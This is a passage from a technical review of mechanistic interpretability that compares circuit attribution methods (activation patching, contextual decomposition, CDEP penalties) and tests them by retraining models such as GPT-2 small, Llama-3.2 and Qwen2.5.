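| 8.6 | S-inhibition | 0.32 | 0.47 | 1.82 |
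| 5.5 | Induction | 0.22 | 0.37 | 1.51 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate-token | 0.16 | 0.32 | 1.12 |
| 4.11 | Previous-token | −0.04 | −0.02 | 0.44 |

This is the most direct evidence that a head's effect depends on which other heads are working. The gain from head 8.6 varies nearly sixfold across combinations of the other nine heads, and each of the three name movers helps in some combinations and does harm in others.

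Heads 9.9, 10.0 and 4.11 rank 12th, 10th and 7th out of 144 in the noising experiment by Vaidyanathan and colleagues. Aghilar and colleagues say that activation patching barely detects these heads, but that is true only of the version they use, which restores one head while the other nine stay ablated.

For each pair, Aghilar and colleagues also recorded the largest positive and largest negative interaction in any combination. Pairs of the induction head and an S-inhibition head averaged 0.383 and −0.003, so the two heads depend on each other and almost never duplicate each other. The values for the induction head and the duplicate-token head were 0 and −0.226. This redundancy fits the original account of the circuit, in which both heads signal by different routes that a name is repeated.

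Pairs of name movers had both positive and negative interactions, averaging 0.272 and −0.165 respectively. Aghilar and colleagues had predicted that heads with the same role would mainly duplicate each other, and they say the results confirm this. But their figures suggest the opposite, both for the name movers and for the S-inhibition heads, whose corresponding averages were 0.200 and −0.039.

The extended analysis covered 26 heads, including three that are not in the circuit Wang and colleagues described and leaving out three that are. The gain from the negative name mover 10.7 ranged from −2.02 to 1.78. This agrees with the finding that 10.7 opposes the right answer in the intact model but supports it when the name movers are removed.

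### Do the backups respond to the name movers?

Two of these studies seem to disagree about the backup heads. Gong and colleagues plotted the interaction for each pair of heads and found strong interactions between the name movers and their backups. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured how each backup interacts with the three name movers as a group. The interaction was at most 0.02 in either direction for heads 10.10, 10.1 and 9.0, although these heads behave much like name movers.

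| | Gong and colleagues | Vaidyanathan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement for a removed head | Zero | Its output on a sentence with three other names |
| Measure | Size of the interaction in the logits, without a sign | Signed interaction in the logit difference |
| Name movers removed | One at a time | All three together |

The overall results are compatible. The interactions that Vaidyanathan and colleagues report for the eight backups add up to −1.06, and the joint ablation by Gong and colleagues gives −0.72 for the two groups. The figures differ partly because the first leaves out interactions among the backups. Both show substantial duplication, but two heads, 11.2 and 10.2, account for about four fifths of the −1.06. Head 11.2 lowers the logit difference by 0.36 in the intact model and raises it by 0.24 when the name movers are missing.

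The different measures probably explain much of the remaining disagreement. Gong and colleagues found that less than 1% of each backup's effect lay along the direction that separates the two names. A pair of heads can therefore interact strongly in the logits as a whole but hardly at all in the logit difference.

The value that replaces a component's output may matter too. A name mover set to zero writes nothing, but one given its output from another sentence still writes a name, though the wrong one. A backup that responds to the absence of any name would therefore react only to zeroing. This is a conjecture. The method of Gong and colleagues does not require zeroing, since its AUC was 0.974 with means and 0.961 with outputs drawn from random prompts and positions. Running both replacements on the same sentences and reporting the signed logit difference would show whether the conjecture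 is correct.

The label "backup" covers more than one role. Wang and colleagues chose the eight backup heads because each had an effect above a threshold after they removed the name movers. A head whose effect was the same before and after the removal would also qualify. Head 10.10 seems to be one of these, contributing alongside the name movers rather than replacing them.

### What contextual decomposition can detect

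CD-T takes its activations from one intact run and assigns cross-terms to γ by rule. Neither Gong and colleagues nor Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested CD-T, so its behaviour on interacting components must be inferred from its equations. The table applies those equations to four small functions. Parts A and B each have an activation of 1 and a reference mean of 0, and the last column compares CD-T's score for the pair with its score for each part.

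| Output | Relation | Cost of removing B | CD-T score for B | True interaction | Interaction from CD-T's scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | Independent | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| a · b | Each needs the other | 1 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| min(a + b, 1) | Both active, either is enough | 0 | ½ | −1 | 0 |
| a + (1 − a) · b | B is a dormant backup for A | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

When each part needs the other, CD-T gives both a score of zero, because the whole output is a cross-term. Scoring the two together recovers the interaction, but the analyst has to know which pair to try. The zero scores resemble the results of denoising, which also attributed little of the effect to the S-inhibition heads. CD-T's scores against the output should therefore correlate better with denoising effects than with noising effects. Comparing all three for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small would test this.

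CD-T has an advantage over single ablation when two parts, A and B, are both active and either is enough to produce the full output. Removing B alone doesn't change the output, but CD-T still gives B half the credit when the minimum of z and 1 is calculated with a ReLU, as z − ReLU(z − 1). This may be why Hsu and colleagues could recover the backup heads 10.2, 10.6 and 10.10 from an intact model, where the backups as a group already contribute 0.57 to the logit difference. However, the scores don't show that B duplicates A, because B looks like an independent contributor with a smaller effect.

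A dormant backup gets a score of zero, the same as an irrelevant component, and scoring it together with A does not reveal the difference. This result depends on how the rule treats biases. The original rule for recurrent networks counts a bias as neutral, so it would keep the term 1 · b and give B a score of 1. But no rule for the later layers can fix the problem if the backup's own output changes when the primary component is removed, because CD-T starts from the output in the intact run. This happens with the documented backups, whose outputs grew by about 15% when Gong and colleagues removed the name movers.

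CD-T's pruning step ablates many heads at once, so it can respond to some interactions between them. But it can only discard heads that the scores have selected, so it cannot add a backup head that the scores missed.

A possible remedy is to run the decomposition twice, once on the intact model and once with a suspected primary set ablated, and to rank heads by how much their scores grow. The heads that CD-T selects in its first round could serve as the primary set. Scoring would take roughly twice as much computation. In experiments by Gong and colleagues, the same change raised the AUC of an ordinary gradient score from 0.650 to 0.911, but no one has tested whether it would work as well for contextual decomposition.

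## Tests by retraining the model

Researchers can also test an attribution by retraining the network. If a score measures how much the network relies on a cue, training the network to lower that score should make it rely on the cue less. If a circuit performs a task, training only that circuit should change how well the network does the task without changing most of its other behaviour.

### Penalising a score during training

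Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretations are Useful*, proposed contextual decomposition explanation penalization (CDEP). It adds a second term to the loss, the quantity that training minimises:

loss = prediction error + λ · sum over i and S of ‖β(xᵢ, S) − t(i, S)‖₁

Here β(xᵢ, S) is the contextual decomposition score of input group S in example i, with one number for each class. The target t(i, S) is the score a person thinks the group should have, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The target is zero for a cue the network should ignore. If such a cue scores 0.8 for one class and −0.3 for the other, the penalty is 1.1λ.

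A network with a low β for a cue may still use that cue through the cross-terms in γ. A better test is whether the network improves on data where the cue no longer predicts the right answer.

Rieger and colleagues first tested CDEP on 19,372 photographs of benign skin lesions and 2,282 of malignant ones. About half of the benign photographs show a coloured patch and none of the malignant ones do, so a network can recognise many benign lesions from the patch alone. They located the patches automatically by colour and penalised the patches' scores. They compared CDEP with Right for the Right Reasons (RRR), a 2017 method that penalises the gradient of the loss with respect to the unwanted inputs. In the table, AUC is the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a network ranks malignant lesions above benign ones. F1 combines the share of cancers found with the share of cancer predictions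 that are correct.

| Training | AUC, images without patches | F1, images without patches | AUC, all images | F1, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Ordinary, leaving out images with patches | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| RRR | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| CDEP | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.60 |

CDEP did best on every measure, but the gains are small, and training without the patch images achieves about half of them. The comparison is unfair to RRR, which used so much memory that the researchers had to train it with small batches and could not search widely for good settings. The data contain no malignant lesions with patches, the case in which the shortcut would do most harm. Pasting patches onto images of cancers would test this case.

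Heat maps from GradCAM, another attribution method, showed less importance on the patches after training with CDEP. But both networks still used the ruler that doctors often place beside a suspicious lesion, which nobody had penalised. By a rough count, rulers appear in 13% of the malignant images and 5% of the benign ones. The penalty therefore seems to have reduced the network's reliance on the patches without making it avoid shortcuts in general.

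### Digits and text

The next tests used handwritten digits with an artificial cue. In one dataset, each digit has its own colour in the training images, and the colours are inverted in the test images. In the other, the shade of a grey patch in a corner indicates the digit in the training images but not in the test images. The table gives test accuracy, including for Expected Gradients, a penalty based on gradients averaged over several inputs.

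| Cue | Ordinary training | CDEP | RRR | Expected Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.2% | 31.0% | 0.2% | 10.0% |
| Grey patch | 60.1% | 97.2% | 99.0% | 97.8% |

All three penalties worked on the grey patch, which occupies its own part of the image. Colour is harder because it lies on the same pixels as the digit. Rieger and colleagues penalised the scores of single pixels, which carry colour but not shape, so the network had to rely more on groups of pixels. Only CDEP beat chance (10%), but its accuracy was still only 31%. In a 2021 review, Singh and colleagues present this result as a step towards a reality check.

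For text, Rieger and colleagues planted cues in film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank and tested an LSTM on reviews without the bias.

| Planted cue (positive / negative reviews) | Ordinary training | CDEP |
|---|---|---|
| "text" / "video", in every review | 56.6% | 75.4% |
| "a" / "the", in 27% of reviews | 57.8% | 68.2% |
| "she" / "he", in 2% of reviews | 64.2% | 78.0% |

The last row covers only test reviews that contain one of the pronouns. These improvements are good evidence that contextual decomposition scores reflect something the network uses, since changing the scores changed its predictions in the expected direction. They don't show that the scores are more accurate than those from other methods, because the text experiments didn't test a penalty based on another method's scores.

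CDEP needs only first derivatives, whereas gradient penalties need second derivatives. This makes CDEP less computationally demanding when most layers are frozen, as in the skin-lesion experiment. When Rieger and colleagues trained a full network on the grey-patch task, CDEP took 17.1 seconds per pass through the data, compared with 11.2 for RRR and 17.8 for Expected Gradients, and it used the most memory. For networks trained in full, these measurements do not support their claim that CDEP is much less computationally demanding.

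### Independent comparisons

*Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019), which introduced Expected Gradients, criticises CDEP for scoring only one group of inputs at a time and for being harder to apply to new architectures. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) later compared six correction methods on the same data. The table gives test accuracy for two of them.

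| Training | Digits with grey patch | Clothing with grey patch | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.9% | 58.3% | 88.4% |
| CDEP | 97.1% | 76.7% | 87.9% |
| RRR | 98.8% | 89.4% | 88.1% |
| Ordinary, on data without the patch | 98.8% | 89.1% | – |

CDEP helped on both artificial datasets but did worse than RRR, especially on the clothing images. No method improved accuracy on skin lesions. This makes the practical benefit less certain, though it does not directly contradict the earlier result, which was measured by AUC and F1.

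Friedrich and colleagues also measured how strongly three explanation methods focused on the unwanted cue. On skin lesions, CDEP lowered this figure from 35.2% to 5.4% according to GradCAM and from 33.2% to 25.5% according to input gradients, but raised it from 63.6% to 67.4% according to LIME. RRR penalises input gradients, and it lowered the input-gradient figure to 0.0% on both artificial datasets, while LIME still gave 32.1% and 27.4%. A score that training has pushed down is no longer independent evidence of what the network relies on.

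CDEP has remained in use as a correction method. For example, *Reveal to Revise* (2023) includes CDEP and RRR among the correction steps in a repeated cycle of finding and fixing biases.

### Training only the circuit

Nur'aini and colleagues used their signed CD-T score to find circuits for Indonesian sentiment in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They then trained only the circuit's heads and the layer normalisation on Acehnese, Buginese, Javanese or Minangkabau, using 25 to 100 examples. The circuit had about 63 heads in the smaller model and 53 (of 672) in the larger one, and training changed about 2.4% of the parameters.

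Before this training, they ablated the circuit and three control sets with the same number of heads. These are the results on Indonesian, as percentages of the full model's accuracy:

| Heads | Faithfulness, 1B | Knockout, 1B | Faithfulness, 3B | Knockout, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit | 80.99% | 52.82% | 73.44% | 53.91% |
| Random, outside the circuit | 42.96% | 14.08% | 37.89% | 4.30% |
| Scores near zero | 41.20% | 1.76% | 37.50% | 9.77% |
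| Negative scores | 39.08% | 3.87% | 34.77% | 31.25% |

Nur'aini and colleagues suggest that backup components keep the controls partly faithful, but guessing could also explain the controls' partial faithfulness. Guessing among three labels is right a third of the time, about 45% of the smaller model's 73.5% test accuracy on Indonesian. Knockout is more informative, since losing 53% of that accuracy would leave about 35%, so ablating the circuit reduces the smaller model almost to guessing.

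The pruning had already favoured the circuit on both measures, so the target languages are a somewhat fairer test than Indonesian, which the researchers used to find the circuit. In the larger model, knocking out the circuit reduced accuracy on these languages by 9% to 33%, while knocking out random heads reduced it by at most 6%.

Removing the heads with negative scores reduced the larger model's accuracy by 31.25%. This is a problem for the signed score, because removing heads that oppose the right label should improve accuracy. Some of these heads evidently support the task in a way that the score does not capture.

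### Other heads learn the task too

The next table gives accuracy after training, averaged over target languages, training set sizes and four random seeds. The Indonesian column shows whether the model can still classify sentiment in the original language, and the topic column gives its accuracy on a different task in Indonesian. LoRA is a common method that trains small added matrices instead of the original weights.

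| What they trained | Target, 1B | Target, 3B | Indonesian, 1B | Indonesian, 3B | Topic, 1B | Topic, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 49.8% | 30.1% | 73.5% | 56.0% | 51.3% | 20.0% |
| Circuit | 54.4% | 58.7% | 69.5% | 77.0% | 69.3% | 68.5% |
| Random heads outside the circuit | 53.6% | 58.7% | 70.3% | 77.1% | 64.3% | 70.3% |
| Heads with negative scores | 53.2% | 59.7% | 69.7% | 76.7% | 69.2% | 58.1% |
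| Heads with scores near zero | 50.5% | 58.0% | 65.5% | 76.3% | 58.7% | 45.3% |
| LoRA | 50.3% | 55.1% | 73.0% | 73.1% | 48.5% | 32.4% |
| All parameters | 55.3% | 60.1% | 62.4% | 71.5% | 12.2% | 5.0% |

Training random heads outside the circuit worked about as well as training the circuit. In the larger model, the two did equally well on the target languages, although knocking out the random heads before training had reduced performance on Indonesian by only 4.30%. Layer normalisation does not explain the similarity. In the smaller model, training only layer normalisation raised target accuracy to just 50.7%, while training heads without layer normalisation gave 54.2% for the circuit and 53.4% for random heads.

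Nur'aini and colleagues distinguish editing, in which training changes a mechanism that already performs the task, from recruitment, in which training gives the task to heads that previously contributed little to it. They interpret the success of random heads as recruitment, but argue that the circuit is still the better target because training it gives the most balanced results and knockout evidence supports it. The balance is clearer in the smaller model, where accuracy on an emotion task stayed at 40.2% after circuit training but fell to 36.1% after training random heads. In the larger model, random heads did slightly better than the circuit on topics and slightly worse on emotions.

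Some of the improvement may come from learning the answer format. On the target languages, the larger model started below the 33% expected from guessing, and its topic accuracy rose from 20% to about 70% after training on sentiment alone. Sentiment examples can teach a model to reply with one of the permitted words, even though they cannot teach it topics. Many different sets of heads might learn to do this. Training on the same sentences with randomly assigned labels would show how much of the gain comes from the format.

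Training all parameters seems to cause severe forgetting, but the resulting topic scores are below chance (14% for seven labels), so the model may have started answering with labels from the wrong task. Every method also used the same learning rate, which may have been poorly suited to training all parameters.

### A harder task and another model

Nur'aini and colleagues repeated the experiment on XNLI, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They first trained Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-1B on 250 English examples and found the circuits in the resulting models. They then trained each model on Thai, Vietnamese, Spanish or Chinese.

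| What they trained | Qwen, target | Qwen, English | Llama, target | Llama, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English examples only | 62.6% | 74.4% | 44.4% | 47.0% |
| Circuit | 63.5% | 72.0% | 46.8% | 47.0% |
| Average of the three control sets | 64.5% | 73.3% | 46.7% | 45.8% |
| LoRA | 63.1% | 71.6% | 46.3% | 46.4% |
| All parameters | 39.5% | 42.0% | 34.1% | 34.1% |

In Qwen, the controls did better than the circuit on the new languages and also preserved English better. The Llama results are less informative because the model was not far above chance even in English.

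The knockout evidence is also weaker here. In English, ablating the circuit reduced Qwen's accuracy by 43.7%, compared with 33.4% for random heads. The gap was larger for Llama (50.1% and 21.4%), but on Thai, ablating random heads reduced Llama's accuracy more than ablating the circuit did (31.4% and 23.5%).

### Why successful retraining does not confirm an attribution

Training adjusts the weights it is allowed to change until the output improves, so it can succeed with components that had no previous role in the task. Wang and Veitch (*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, 2025) demonstrated this with a 7-billion-parameter model of 1,024 attention heads. They selected the 16 heads whose activations best distinguished true answers from false ones. Adding a fixed vector to these heads' outputs made the model's answers more truthful, and the same procedure worked much less well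 on random heads. This looked like strong evidence that truthfulness depends on the selected heads.

They then used training to find the best possible edit at each location. For a layer with head outputs o and output matrix W, the edit to the residual stream r is

r′ = r + (a · o) W b

Training sets the vectors a and b, but b can be nonzero only for the selected heads. Optimised edits to 16 random heads often worked as well as edits to the selected ones, and about as well as edits to all the heads. Five of 24 single heads chosen at random were also as effective, and none of those five had distinguished true from false answers well. The edits are less local than they seem, because a can take input from every head in the layer. Even so, an edit that works equally well in many places cannot show where the model normally does the task.

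*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) had found a similar problem with editing stored facts. Causal tracing (a form of activation patching) explained at most 3.2% of the variation in an edit's success beyond what the choice of layer already explained.

*CircuitKIT* (2026) compared circuits with random selections of components, using eight selection methods and two models. In each case, it trained 30% of the model's components on yes-or-no reading questions and froze the rest. Across the 16 combinations, circuits and random selections differed in accuracy by 0.1 percentage points on average. Training either kept the model's predictions of ordinary text closer to the original than full training did, so the protection came from freezing 70% of the model, regardless of which components were frozen.

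The same toolkit tested CD-T's ranking for pruning, which removes components permanently. With 30% of its heads and MLPs removed, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct kept 50.2% of its accuracy using CD-T's ranking, 51.9% using a random ranking and 102.7% using the best method. This result covers only one task and one random seed, but it is a reason not to assume that a ranking with a good circuit score will work well when used to change the model.

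*Adaptation Circuits for Compute-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) also reports a positive result. Training a circuit of about 15% of a vision model gave a score of 77.8, compared with 74.4 for LoRA with a similar number of parameters and 75.5 for full training. This comparison supports circuit selection as a training method, but showing that the particular components matter also requires the circuit to beat random selections of the same size.

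### Separating editing from recruitment

Comparing the chosen heads with a random set of the same size shows whether the choice of heads affects the result, but not how the retrained model works. To find that out, researchers would have to repeat the knockouts after training. Nur'aini and colleagues report knockouts only for the models before training on the target languages.

Suppose researchers train randomly chosen heads whose knockout originally lowered performance by 4%. If knocking out the same heads after training lowers it by 30%, while knocking out an untrained random set still lowers it by about 4%, the model has come to rely on the trained heads. Knocking out the original circuit in the retrained model would then test whether these heads have replaced it. If performance holds up, they can do the task without the circuit. If it drops sharply, they probably work through the circuit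 or alongside it. Knocking out the trained heads and the circuit together would measure their interaction.

If circuit training instead edits the existing circuit, the original heads should still be necessary afterwards, and a new search should find mostly the same heads. The new search matters because fine-tuning can preserve what a circuit does while changing which heads do it, as *Circuit Condensation* (2026) notes.

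*Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) describes a case that looks more like editing. In several chat models, certain attention heads make the model follow a misleading hint about the answer. These heads already attend strongly to the hinted answer before post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. But this evidence comes from attention weights, and the researchers did not patch single heads in the models from before post-training.

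Another approach is to search for a circuit within the changes that training made. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) does this by comparing prompts that elicit a newly learned behaviour with the same prompts without the part that elicits it. It ranks the parts of the update, eliminates some of them and verifies the result, using a separate set of prompts for each step so that the circuit isn't tested on the data used to select it.
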